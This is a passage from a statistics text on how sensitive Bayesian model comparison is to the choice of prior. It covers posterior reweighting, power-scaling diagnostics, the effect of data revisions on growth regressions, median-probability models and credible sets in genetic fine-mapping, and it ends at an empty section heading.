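It makes sense to begin with the posterior itself, because modest changes to the prior can reorder hypotheses only if several of them are still in contention. Two simple measures are the leader's weight and the number of hypotheses that together hold half the probability. Another is the effective number of hypotheses,

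effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the posterior weight of hypothesis i. The quantity in brackets is the entropy of the posterior. The effective number is 1 if a single hypothesis has all the probability, and N if N hypotheses share it equally.

| Posterior weights | Leader's weight | Hypotheses holding half | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and trade example, equal prior weights | 55% | 1 | 2.3 |
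| 0.32, 0.26, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.08 | 32% | 2 | 4.5 |
| One at 50%, a million sharing the rest | 50% | 1 | 2,000 |
| One at 1%, a million sharing the rest | 1% | about 495,000 | about 920,000 |

The long tail in the third row barely changes the number of hypotheses that hold half the probability, but it raises the effective number of hypotheses to 2,000. In the last row, the most probable hypothesis is secure in its rank even though the probability is widely spread, so the analyst also needs the ratio of its probability to that of the second.

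A posterior concentrated on a few models may also depend on the prior. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2009) show in *Benchmark Priors Revisited* that fixing the width of the parameter priors in advance tends to concentrate the posterior on a tiny set of models, which they call the supermodel effect. Analysts therefore have to measure the posterior's spread across models again under each alternative prior.

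If a random search has covered only part of the list, the measures describe only that part. Suppose the visited models hold 70% of the total probability and, taken alone, have an effective number of 5,000. If a million unvisited models share the other 30% equally, the effective number for the whole list is about 45,000.

### Reweighting a finished analysis

Changing the prior weights of the hypotheses leaves their marginal likelihoods alone, so the analyst can calculate the new posterior from the old one:

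new posterior weight ∝ old posterior weight × (new prior weight ÷ old prior weight)

Suppose an ecologist compares five explanations for the decline of a bird population. The cause is a different pesticide in each of A, B and C, a disease in D, and the loss of nesting sites in E. The ecologist gives them equal prior weights, while a colleague prefers the weights in the fourth column. All the figures are invented.

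| Hypothesis | Old posterior | Old prior | New prior | Old posterior × ratio of priors | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.91, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The order changes from A, B, C, D, E to C, B, A, E, D, although no prior weight has changed by more than a factor of two. The probability that some pesticide is responsible rises only from 0.78 to 0.79.

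The total of 0.91 is also the average probability that the hypotheses give the data under the new prior, divided by the same average under the old one. Because this ratio is close to 1, the data give almost no reason to prefer either prior.

Suppose a third ecologist takes a weighted average of these two priors, giving the colleague's prior weight s. A leads when s is below 0.375, B when s is between 0.375 and 0.6, and C when s is above 0.6. B leads when the two priors are weighted equally, although it leads under neither one alone, so comparing only the original two would miss it. When different hypotheses lead under two priors, the priors between them are also worth checking.

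### Hypotheses that the search never visited

Reweighting is exact when the analyst has scored every hypothesis. When the list is long, the old posterior usually comes from a random search, and any hypothesis the search never visited has an estimated weight of zero. Reweighting multiplies that estimate by a ratio of priors, so it stays at zero under any new prior.

Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 in 100,000 under the old prior. A search that draws 10,000 hypotheses independently from that posterior has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the new prior raises its weight by a factor of 100,000 relative to the others, its posterior probability should rise to about one half. But if the search missed it, reweighting the drawn hypotheses would still give it zero probability.

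Reweighting could easily have missed the top model in the childhood obesity study. Under the Jeffreys model prior, the model with all 47 variables ranked first, even though the data favoured a 12-variable model over it by a factor in the billions. A search of a few million steps under equal weights would almost certainly have missed the full model, so reweighting its results to the Jeffreys prior would have put a different model first.

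Even hypotheses that the search has visited can be too rare to give a reliable answer. In the 41-variable growth problem, moving from equal weights to the Jeffreys prior multiplies the weight of a six-variable model by 249 relative to a ten-variable one. Suppose 1% of 100,000 draws have six variables and the rest have ten. After reweighting, that 1% supplies more than 70% of the total. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which for draws with weights w is

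(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

In this case it is about 1,950, so 100,000 draws are worth fewer than 2,000.

Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, combine this measure with the Pareto k, which describes how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. Reweighting is usually unreliable when k exceeds 0.7. In their test with a ten-dimensional normal distribution, the estimate failed only for a prior narrower than the range of values consistent with the data, and k flagged the failure. But both measures use only the existing draws. If the ratio of new to old prior is about the same for every visited hypothesis, the weights are nearly equal and neither measure gives a warning, however much probability the new prior gives to hypotheses outside the sample.

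The analyst can correct for missing hypotheses by finding those whose prior probability rises by the largest factor under the new prior, such as the model with no variables or the model with all of them, then calculating their marginal likelihoods and adding them to the list. If that changes the answer, or if there are too many such hypotheses to score, it is safer to run a new search under the new prior.

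Two searches can give different results even under the same prior if one explores too little of the model space. Steel reports that Jesús Crespo Cuaresma got rather different results on the African growth data after replacing a method that looks only for the best models with a random search. The original method had apparently not explored enough of the space. One way to test a search is to compare how often it visited each model with that model's posterior weight calculated from the formula. The two should agree closely if the search has run long enough.

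### Reweighting the parameter priors

Changing the prior on a hypothesis's parameters changes its marginal likelihood, but the correction is simple in principle if the analyst already has a sample of parameter values from the old posterior. The analyst divides the new prior density by the old one at each sampled value, and the average of these ratios estimates the new marginal likelihood divided by the old.

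Hu and McEwen used a more stable estimator based on the same reweighting. They applied it to a cosmological model in which the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe, relative to variations in density, is uncertain. Changing the prior on that strength from uniform on a logarithmic scale to uniform on the ordinary scale divided the model's marginal likelihood by about 17. Reweighting took about ten minutes and gave an answer consistent with a full refit, which took more than 1,000 hours of processor time.

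The reweighted estimate had an error of 0.33 in natural log units, or a factor of about 1.4. That is accurate enough to detect a change by a factor of 17, but too rough to settle the order of closely ranked hypotheses.

*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* describes how to check a range of widths for the parameter prior with one extra fit. The analyst treats the width as unknown, gives it a uniform prior over that range and fits the enlarged model. The ratio of the posterior densities at two widths then equals the ratio of the marginal likelihoods at those widths.

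The paper applies the method to nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events. With the four models for pooling studies, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect exceeded 100 for almost every prior width. When the analysis also allowed for selective publication, which increased the number of models to 36, the Bayes factor was close to 1 or lower at every width. The two analyses reached different conclusions, even though each was robust to the width of the prior. Varying the priors over a fixed list of models cannot show whether the list omits an important explanation.

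### Power-scaling the prior and the likelihood

Unlike the checks above, the one that Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) developed in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* does not require the analyst to supply an alternative prior. The analyst instead raises the existing prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For example, a normal prior with standard deviation σ becomes one with standard deviation σ/√α. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood (the probability of the data at each parameter value) to imitate having more or fewer observations.

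Neither change requires a new fit. The analyst takes the sample of parameter values θ from the original posterior and gives each one the weight

p(θ)^(α−1) for the prior, or p(y | θ)^(α−1) for the likelihood

The weighted sample then approximates the new posterior. This technique is called importance sampling. When α is near 1, the weights are nearly equal, so the original sample usually covers the new posterior well.

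Kallioinen and colleagues score how far each parameter's posterior moves, and treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α changes by a factor of two. The pattern of scores suggests a cause of the sensitivity.

| Sensitive to the prior | Sensitive to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
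|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate the prior |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak relative to the prior |

Data can be weak when researchers study a rare event. If they expect it in about one case in 1,000 and find none in 100 cases, their estimate of its rate depends mostly on the prior.

To illustrate a conflict, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, including wrist and abdomen circumference. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, and all the estimates looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient scored 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so one centimetre of wrist corresponds to a larger difference in body fat, and the shared prior was too narrow for the wrist coefficient. After they scaled each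 prior to the variation in its measurement, the prior score fell to 0.00 and the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

### Why power-scaling cannot test equal weights

The same check can be applied to the prior weights of the hypotheses, but if those weights are equal, the sensitivity score is always zero. With N hypotheses, each has a prior weight of 1/N. Raising the weights to the power α gives every hypothesis (1/N)^α, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 1/N again. The posterior is therefore the same for every α, whatever the data are.

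Kallioinen and colleagues note that power-scaling does not affect flat priors on parameters, and equal weights are the equivalent for a list of hypotheses. With equal weights, power-scaling would therefore show no sensitivity even when every posterior weight is small and the ranking is fragile. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn more generally that a clean result shows only that the method found no sensitivity to power-scaling.

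The covariance result from Giordano and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The effect of a small change in α is proportional to the covariance between the quantity of interest and the logarithm of the prior. With equal prior weights, that logarithm is constant, so the covariance is zero and a small change in α has no effect.

Unequal prior weights remove only part of the problem. Power-scaling changes the prior odds between two hypotheses from πᵢ/πⱼ to (πᵢ/πⱼ)^α, so it cannot reorder two hypotheses that start with the same weight, such as two regressions with the same number of variables under the Jeffreys model prior.

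In the growth regressions, power-scaling would not reveal how sensitive the conclusions are to the prior if the analyst started by giving every model equal weight. If each of 41 candidate variables has a fixed prior probability of inclusion and the expected number included is seven, setting α to 2 lowers the expected number to 1.7, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 12.8. If the prior probability is one half, which gives every model equal weight, the expected number is 20.5 for every α. Yet changing the expected number from seven to 20.5 reversed the conclusions about several variables in Ley and Steel's analysis.

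An analyst who power-scales the parameter priors when comparing hypotheses must rescale each altered prior to integrate to 1 before computing the marginal likelihood. For example, a normal density with standard deviation σ integrates to 1, but its square integrates to about 0.28/σ. This constant cancels within one hypothesis but not in comparisons between hypotheses, and it changes if the analyst switches from metres to centimetres.

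When the prior weights are equal, a better check is to vary them according to a relevant feature of the hypotheses. For regressions, the analyst can multiply a model's prior weight by a factor t for each variable it includes. In the schooling and trade example, setting t to 0.9 lowers the posterior weight of the model with both variables from 0.55 to 0.52 and raises that of the model with schooling alone from 0.42 to 0.44. Power-scaling the prior weights changes neither posterior weight.

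Another option is to mix in an alternative prior, as in the ecologists' compromise. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) treats power-scaling as one case of a wider method of adding an adjustable parameter to the prior and measuring how quickly the marginal likelihood changes with it. That parameter can be the share given to an alternative prior. If rᵢ is the ratio of hypothesis i's alternative prior weight to its original one and r̄ is the posterior average of these ratios, a small share s changes the hypothesis's posterior weight pᵢ by about s × pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). For A in the bird example, the change is 0.32 × (0.5 − 0.91), or −0.13, per unit of s, so the mixture detects a dependence that power-scaling cannot.

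Other recent work extends the range of priors that analysts can test. *Power-scaled Bayesian Inference with Score-based Generative Models* (2025) raises a prior that a neural network learned from images of underground rock to powers from 0.25 to 1.5, and higher powers give sharper, more regular layers. The software *bayprior* (2026) checks for conflict between prior and data before the analyst fits a model, using exact formulas for certain standard priors. Both deal with priors on quantities inside a model, so an analyst with a long list of equally weighted hypotheses still has to vary those weights separately.

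### Small changes to the data

A small change to the data that doubles one hypothesis's marginal likelihood has the same effect as doubling its prior weight. If measurement error could easily produce such a change, the ranking of the hypotheses is fragile even when everyone agrees on the prior.

Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, tested this on growth regressions. In one of the two methods they examined, a regression's marginal likelihood is approximately proportional to

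n^(−d/2) × SSE^(−n/2)

where n is the number of countries, d is the number of variables and SSE is the sum of squared errors, which measures how badly the regression fits. With 88 countries, the last term raises the error to the power −44. If a data revision lowers the error of every regression containing one variable by 1.5%, that variable's probability relative to the others rises by a factor of 0.985^(−44), or about 1.9.

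By the same formula, a small difference in fit can decide a ranking. If two regressions are the same size and one has 1.7 times the posterior probability of the other, a 1.2% change in the error of one is enough to make them equally probable.

Economists take most of their income figures from the Penn World Table, which adjusts national incomes for price differences and is revised from time to time. Ciccone and Jarocinski repeated the analysis of 67 candidate variables with successive versions of the table, each time for growth from 1960 to 1996. Growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 had a correlation of 93%, but the inclusion probabilities of many variables changed substantially. Ten variables had probabilities above one half in at least one of these two versions. Eight of them were below one half in the other version, with a difference of more than 40 percentage points in each case.

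The inclusion probability of the price of investment goods fell from 98% to 2%, and that of the share of land in the tropics fell from 70% to 5%. The inclusion probability of fertility rose from 3% in version 6.0 to 91% in version 6.2. Within each version, though, the two methods' inclusion probabilities differed by an average of only one percentage point, so checking robustness by switching methods would have revealed almost none of this instability.

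Ciccone and Jarocinski also tested whether the revisions had only moved probability between similar variables. They grouped variables that measured much the same thing and calculated the probability that at least one member of each group belonged in the regression. Four groups had a probability above one half in version 6.1 or 6.2, and for three of them it changed by more than 40 percentage points between the two versions. With a dilution prior, five groups had a probability above one half, and two of them changed by that much. Grouping therefore reduced the instability but did not remove it.

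In a further test, they added small random errors to the growth rates in version 6.1, creating 30 artificial data sets whose correlation with the original was between 97.5% and 98%. Seven variables originally had inclusion probabilities above one half, and in an average artificial data set the probabilities for about two of them changed by more than 40 percentage points. They concluded that the income data contain too much error for economists to identify the causes of growth without stronger prior assumptions.

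### The same countries and a more flexible prior

Feldkircher and Zeugner (2012), in *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, replied that much of the instability came from how Ciccone and Jarocinski set up the comparison. The three versions of the database covered 88, 84 and 79 countries, so each revision also changed the sample. According to Steel's summary, using the same countries throughout roughly halved the changes in the results.

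They also replaced the fixed g-prior with the hyper-g prior, which treats g as uncertain. Steel reports that this dramatically reduced the instability, and that the new prior contains less information than the old one. The growth data favour narrower parameter priors, which reduce the effect of differences in fit. For two regressions of equal size on 79 countries, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.74, the Bayes factor falls from 4.6 when g is 1/67² to 3.4 when g is 1/15.

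Narrower priors also spread the probability over more regressions, so the inclusion probabilities depend less on the few that fit best.

*Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants* (2011), a tutorial by the same two economists, includes a short demonstration that divides each variable's highest inclusion probability across the three versions by its lowest, then averages these ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean the revisions made no difference.

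| Prior | All available countries | Same 79 countries |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1/k² | 43 | 19 |
| g = 1/n | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Hyper-g | 3.7 | 5.2 |

These figures are rough because the demonstration uses 5,000 draws, compared with 80 million in the paper. In this run, the choice of prior made a larger difference than the choice of countries.

The reply weakens the claim that the data cannot support any such analysis, but it does not make the original results reliable, because they came from the less stable set-up. Differences between samples also cannot explain the results from the artificial data sets, which were made by adding errors to growth rates from a single version. Stability alone is not enough to recommend a prior, since an analysis that gave every variable an inclusion probability of one half, whatever the data, would be perfectly stable but useless. Versions of the hyper-g prior can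 also penalise useless variables too little, so the analyst should check accuracy as well.

Other economists have added information instead. Rockey and Temple (2016), in *Growth Econometrics for Agnostics and True Believers*, limited how agnostic the prior could be. According to Steel, they required every regression to include initial income and indicators for world regions, which made the results more robust even with later versions of the database. Doppelhofer, Hansen and Weeks (2016) modelled the measurement error directly, using eight versions of the income data, and identified 18 variables related to growth. Their method uses disagreement between the versions as evidence about the size of the errors, so the analyst does not have to choose one version.

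### What to report and when to choose the prior

Kallioinen and colleagues note that empirical studies seldom report sensitivity analyses, although several sets of guidelines for Bayesian research call for them. Discussing the growth study by Sala-i-Martin and colleagues, Steel points out that a prior still influences an analysis when the description omits it.

For a comparison of many hypotheses, a useful report would include:

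- how the analyst drew up the list, and how near-duplicates were counted
- the prior weights and parameter priors, with what they imply in familiar terms, such as the expected number of variables
- the leader's weight, its ratio to the runner-up and the effective number of hypotheses
- the main conclusions under each alternative prior, including the smallest shift in prior odds that would reverse the ranking
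- the share of the total probability that the search covered, if it did not cover the whole list
- the version of the data, and what happened when the analyst changed it within the known margin of error

It would also give the marginal likelihoods of the leading hypotheses, or both their prior and posterior weights, so that readers who disagree with the prior can reweight those hypotheses themselves.

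The same tools make it easy to cheat. An economist could try all eight of Ley and Steel's priors and publish the results from only one. Depending on which one, the economist could report that the Hindu share of the population almost certainly belongs in the growth regression or that it almost certainly does not, and the prior would look conventional either way.

If an effect does not exist, the Bayes factor in its favour averages 1 over repeated data sets, so it can reach 20 in at most one data set in 20. An analyst who picks the most favourable of eight parameter priors could reach 20 in as many as eight data sets in 20, though the actual increase is usually smaller because the priors tend to agree. Averaging the eight Bayes factors brings the limit back to one in 20. If only one of the priors supports the effect, its Bayes factor then has to reach about 160 for the average to reach 20,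 which requires three extra bits of evidence.

It is safest to write down the main prior and the alternatives before seeing any results, and then to report all of them. Sometimes a check reveals a mistake, as it did with the prior for the wrist coefficient, which was narrower than anyone had intended. Kallioinen and colleagues changed that prior for a reason that did not depend on the answer they wanted. They say that changing it might have been wrong if it had expressed real knowledge about wrists and body fat, and they caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. An analyst who changes a prior after seeing the results should publish both versions and give the reason.

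## Which summaries depend less on the prior

Even when the ranking of the hypotheses depends on the prior, other summaries of the same posterior may depend on it much less and can answer many practical questions.

### Claims that many hypotheses share

In the example of the declining bird population, a colleague's prior reordered the five explanations but barely changed the probability that some pesticide was responsible, because the changes within the group largely cancelled. The colleague halved the weight of pesticide A, left B alone and raised C by half. The group's odds depend only on the average of such factors, with each hypothesis counted by its old posterior weight:

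new odds of the group = old odds × (average factor inside the group ÷ average factor outside it)

The average is 0.92 for the three pesticides and 0.86 for the other two explanations, so the odds rose by only 7%.

Suppose another colleague doubts that pesticides matter, and gives each pesticide a prior weight of 0.10 and the disease and the loss of nesting sites 0.35 each. Again no weight changes by more than a factor of two. But now every pesticide's weight is multiplied by 0.5 and both alternatives' weights by 1.75, so the changes don't offset each other, and the probability that a pesticide is responsible falls from 0.78 to 0.50. The order of the three pesticides stays the same.

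A larger group of hypotheses protects only against unsystematic changes to the prior. Suppose 100 equally probable hypotheses support a claim, another 100 contradict it, and the claim has a probability of 0.80. If the analyst doubles or halves each of the 200 prior weights at random, the claim's probability typically moves by about 1.4 percentage points. If the analyst doubles all the supporting weights and halves all the others, the probability rises to 0.94, and the result would be the same with a million hypotheses on each side.

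The common rules for assigning prior probabilities to regressions change them systematically in this way. More than 400 million of the growth regressions that can be built from 41 candidate variables use fewer than ten of them. The prior probability that one of these smaller regressions is right is 0.0002 if every possible regression gets equal weight, and 0.24 under the Jeffreys model prior.

The analyst should therefore report a group's prior probability next to its posterior probability. The pesticides had a prior probability of 0.60 only because they were three of five equally weighted explanations. If the group had started at 0.50, the same data would have given it a posterior probability of 0.70.

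### The median-probability model

Analysts who need one regression for repeated use can choose the median-probability model, which contains every variable with an inclusion probability of at least one half. A variable's inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it. In the childhood obesity data, the median-probability model varied much less between priors than the highest-probability model did.

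Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, worked out when it is also the best single model for prediction. They measure accuracy by squared error, for which the averaged prediction is ideal, so the best single model is the one whose predictions come closest to the average. Let pᵢ be the inclusion probability of variable i and βᵢ its estimated coefficient when a model includes it. If the variables are uncorrelated, the averaged prediction uses the coefficient pᵢβᵢ, whereas a single model has to use either βᵢ or zero. Its extra error is

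Σᵢ qᵢ βᵢ² (lᵢ − pᵢ)²

where lᵢ is 1 if the model includes the variable and 0 if not, and qᵢ is the variable's average squared value in the cases to be predicted. Each term is smallest if the model includes the variable when pᵢ is at least one half and omits it otherwise.

This proof works only if the variables are uncorrelated in the future cases, each coefficient has the same estimate in every model that contains it, and the list of models includes the median-probability model.

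The result also holds for a nested series, in which each model adds a variable to the one before. The variables may be correlated, as long as future cases resemble the data and the estimates are least-squares estimates or a fixed multiple of them, as under a g-prior. The analyst adds up the posterior weights from the smallest model upwards and stops at the model where the total reaches one half.

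Barbieri and Berger illustrate this with four nested regressions on a classic data set of 13 observations.

| Variables in model | Posterior weight, equal prior weights | Posterior weight, prior weights in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.104 |

The highest-probability model has three variables under one prior and two under the other. The median-probability model, where the running total of posterior probability passes one half, has three variables under both priors and also predicts best under both. But a steeper prior, with weights in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9 : 1/16, would reduce it to two variables.

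The theorem concerns prediction under a given prior and does not guarantee that the median-probability model will stay the same when the prior changes. In the schooling and trade example, the sceptical prior lowered trade's inclusion probability below one half, so trade dropped out of the median-probability model, as it did from the highest-probability model.

Barbieri and Berger also tested a case in which every model was wrong, by approximating a logarithmic curve with up to 79 polynomial terms. The median-probability model had a lower average error than the highest-probability model in eight of nine combinations of sample size and parameter prior, and the same error in the ninth. The differences were modest. With 30 observations and one of the priors, the error was 0.89 for the median-probability model, 0.99 for the highest-probability model, and 0.84 for model averaging.

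### What correlated variables do to it

Most real variables are correlated, so the theorem seldom applies exactly. Barbieri and Berger compared all 16 regressions on the same 13 observations, in which the variables are highly correlated. The most probable regression had two variables and 28% of the posterior probability, but its extra error was 8.19. The median-probability model, which added a third variable, had an extra error of only 0.18. The model with all four variables had an extra error of 0.47, though its posterior probability was just 5%. A model's probability can therefore be a poor guide to how well it predicts.

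Merlise Clyde suggested a case in which the median-probability model fails. Suppose at least three candidate variables are nearly identical and excellent predictors, and the analyst allows regressions with at most one of them. The variables share the posterior probability equally, so none reaches the one half needed for inclusion. The median-probability model therefore contains no variables and predicts far worse than any of the others.

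Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, analysed regressions that can include any number of exact copies of a variable. With a g-prior, and when the other variables are uncorrelated, the best single model includes a copy if the probability that at least one copy belongs is above one half. The median-probability model includes a copy only if that copy's own inclusion probability is at least one half. With ten copies and equal prior weights, each copy appears in 512 of the 1,023 combinations of one or more copies. If the probability that at least one belongs is 0.90, each copy therefore has an inclusion probability of about 0.45, and the median-probability model omits them all.

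Correcting the prior for duplication makes this problem worse. To set the prior probability that at least one of ten copies belongs to one half, the analyst can give each copy an independent probability of 0.067. Even if the data prove that at least one copy belongs, no copy's inclusion probability can exceed 0.13. An analyst who uses such a prior should select variables by the group's probability, or merge the copies before starting.

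Choosing a single model works better when the candidate variables are less strongly correlated. Barbieri and colleagues examined 6,025 combinations of correlations and sample sizes for two candidate variables, with equal prior weights. The median-probability model was the best single model in 98% of the combinations when the variables had a correlation of 0.1, and in 75% when it was 0.9. The highest-probability model was best in 97% and 71%, respectively. When either model was not the best, it had nearly always left out a useful variable.

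With three variables, all correlated at 0.9, the median-probability model was best more often (71% against 63%), but its extra error relative to the best model was slightly larger on average. The percentages are shares of points on a grid of possible correlations, so they do not estimate how often the rule works on real data. Barbieri and colleagues warn that the median-probability model can "fail badly" when good prediction depends on including one of many highly correlated variables.

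### Credible sets in gene mapping

Geneticists routinely get posteriors in which no hypothesis has much weight. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants (positions where their DNA differs) that are associated with a disease or a trait such as height. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so many non-causal variants near a causal one show almost the same association. Fine-mapping is the search for the causal variant among them. *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* (Cui, Elzur et al., 2024) gives the simplest case, in which two closely linked variants each have a probability near 50% of being causal, although the evidence that one of them is causal is strong.

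Instead of naming a leader, researchers report a credible set, a list of variants that together have a stated probability of including the causal one. *Multi-population genome-wide association meta-analysis of acute and chronic pancreatitis* (2026) describes a simple way to build one, which assumes that each region contains a single causal variant:

1. Calculate a Bayes factor for each variant, comparing an effect of that variant with no effect.
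2. Divide each Bayes factor by the sum for the region, which gives posterior probabilities under equal prior weights.
3. Rank the variants and add them to the set from the top until their probabilities total 95%.

The size of a 95% set depends heavily on signal strength. In simulations reported in *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci* (2015), the median set contained one variant when a common variant had a strong effect, and 15 when the variant was rarer and its effect weaker. In the second case, about a tenth of the sets contained 96 or more. Some sets are too large to be useful, and in the pancreatitis study, researchers did not try to identify the responsible gene in regions where the set had more than 1,000 variants.

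### How known gene function reorders the set

Equal prior weights ignore what biologists know. *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* (2022) points out that a variant that alters a protein is more likely to be causal than one in an intron, a stretch of a gene that cells cut out before making the protein. *Fine mapping of candidate effector genes for heart rate* (2024) turns such knowledge into prior weights by estimating how much more often associated variants fall into each functional category than chance would predict. A variant's prior weight is

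exp(Σₖ bₖzₖ)

where bₖ is the logarithm of that enrichment for category k, and zₖ is 1 if the variant belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The weight then multiplies the variant's Bayes factor.

The table shows the effect on an invented region with six variants. In the fourth column, variant 3, which alters a protein, gets ten times the prior weight of each of the others. In the last column, variant 6 gets the tenfold weight instead.

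| Variant | Relative Bayes factor | Posterior, equal weights | Posterior, variant 3 favoured | Posterior, variant 6 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

A prior that favours variant 3 changes which variant is most probable, but the 95% credible set still consists of variants 1 to 4. If the prior favours variant 6 instead, the most probable variant stays the same and variant 6 joins the set. A credible set is therefore stable when the prior moves weight among its members, but it changes when the prior adds enough weight to a variant outside it.

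*Combining functional annotation and multi-trait fine-mapping methods improves fine-mapping resolution* (Soenksen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of functional priors on 211 associations between DNA regions and traits such as blood sugar. The priors reduced the median size of the 99% set from 72 variants to 52 and raised the leading variant's median probability from 0.28 to 0.42, but the set grew at 36 associations.

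One region affected two measures of blood sugar, and the prior favoured introns for only one of them. The set of candidate variants shrank from 63 to 8 for that measure and from 15 to 10 for the other, so the prior reversed which measure seemed to locate the causal variant more precisely.

A shorter set is not necessarily more accurate. Soenksen and colleagues warn that if the causal variant has no known function, a functional prior may give too much weight to a harmless neighbour. The same caution applies to *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), which counted variants with a probability above 0.75 at sites that have changed little during mammalian evolution. There were 732 without a functional prior, 1,216 with a standard one and 1,407 with one that included more data on these sites. A prior that favours such sites should raise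 this count, so the increase alone does not show that the added variants are causal.

### Whether the stated probabilities are right

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the variants with a stated probability of 0.9 are causal. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, found that in most of their simulations credible sets contained the causal variant more often than stated. This happens because researchers choose regions with strong associations, so the causal variants they study have larger effects than average.

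For individual variants in real data, the error seems to go the other way. Cui and colleagues used two popular programs, SuSiE and FINEMAP, to analyse ten traits in 366,000 people from UK Biobank, a British health database, and in a random sample of 100,000 of them. Of the variants that had a probability above 0.9 in the sample, 15% with SuSiE and 12% with FINEMAP fell below 0.1 in the full group. If the models had been right, only about 2% should have been false positives.

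Their simulations suggest that the main cause is many small genetic effects that the programs' models leave out. When such effects accounted for 75% of the heritable variation, only about 80% of the variants with a stated probability of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with an expected 97%. Reporting a set of variants instead of the single most probable one does not correct this kind of error, because the set is based on the same probabilities.

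In the latest benchmarks, calibration depends on both the model and the prior. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, simulated traits for 100,000 people with about a million variants. SuSiE and FINEMAP again assigned probabilities that were too high to the variants they ranked as most probable. Adding a functional prior to SuSiE only partly corrected this. Versions of the two programs that allow for many small effects did reasonably well, but did worse when the causal variants were concentrated among variants of a particular kind.

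SBayesRC, the method Wu and colleagues recommend, was well calibrated in all three kinds of simulation. It analyses the whole genome at once and estimates from the data how many variants matter and how much weight to give each functional category. In real data, its high-probability variants replicated more often in an independent sample. These results are good evidence for learning the prior from many regions instead of fixing it separately for each one.

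*Funmap* (2025) describes how a method that learns its prior can overfit when it estimates the importance of many functional categories. It reports better control of false discoveries after limiting how much the categories' estimated effects can vary. Poor data can also make the probabilities unreliable. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) found severe overconfidence when researchers pooled studies that had not all measured the same variants without estimating the missing results.

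### Averaged predictions

An averaged prediction lies within the range of the individual models' predictions, whatever the weights. In the schooling and trade example, the two leading models forecast growth of 3.0% and 3.2%, and the lowest forecast is 2.0%. If a new prior leaves the leading pair with at least 95% of the posterior probability, the average stays between 2.95% and 3.2%, however that probability is split between them.

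But models that give similar predictions for most countries may give different ones for a country unlike any in the data, so the analyst has to check the spread of predictions in each new case. An average can also hide these differences. If two equally probable models forecast 1% and 5%, the average is 3%, which neither model forecasts. An analyst who reports only the average leaves out both an explanation of the outcome and a warning that the forecasts differ.

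### Fitting one larger model

The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to avoid the list of models where possible. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model* (2013), he argues that it is better to fit one model containing all the variables, with an informative prior that pulls their coefficients towards zero. Averaging over models with and without a variable also shrinks its coefficient, but indirectly, by giving some probability to a coefficient of exactly zero. When the candidate models are incompatible, he would build a larger model that includes them as special cases and allows a continuous range of possibilities between them.

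The earlier example of an estimate three standard errors from zero shows the advantage. Widening the parameter prior from 10 to 1,000 standard errors leaves the larger model's estimate at about 3. But averaging that model with a no-effect model, with equal prior weights, gives 2.66 under the narrower prior and 0.25 under the wider one, because the posterior probability of an effect falls sharply.

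The larger model still depends on its prior when the prior is narrow. A prior with a width of one standard error halves the estimate. This matters in the growth data, where 72 countries provide little information about 41 coefficients. Gelman accepts that averaging can do better if the analyst has to use uninformative priors within the models.

Fitting one model also provides neither the probability that an effect is exactly zero nor a ranking of sets of variables. Gelman has little interest in such rankings, but they matter to a geneticist looking for a causal variant. Some hypotheses have no natural intermediate cases. For example, two evolutionary trees that group the same species differently usually cannot both be partly right.

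### Weighting models by how well they predict

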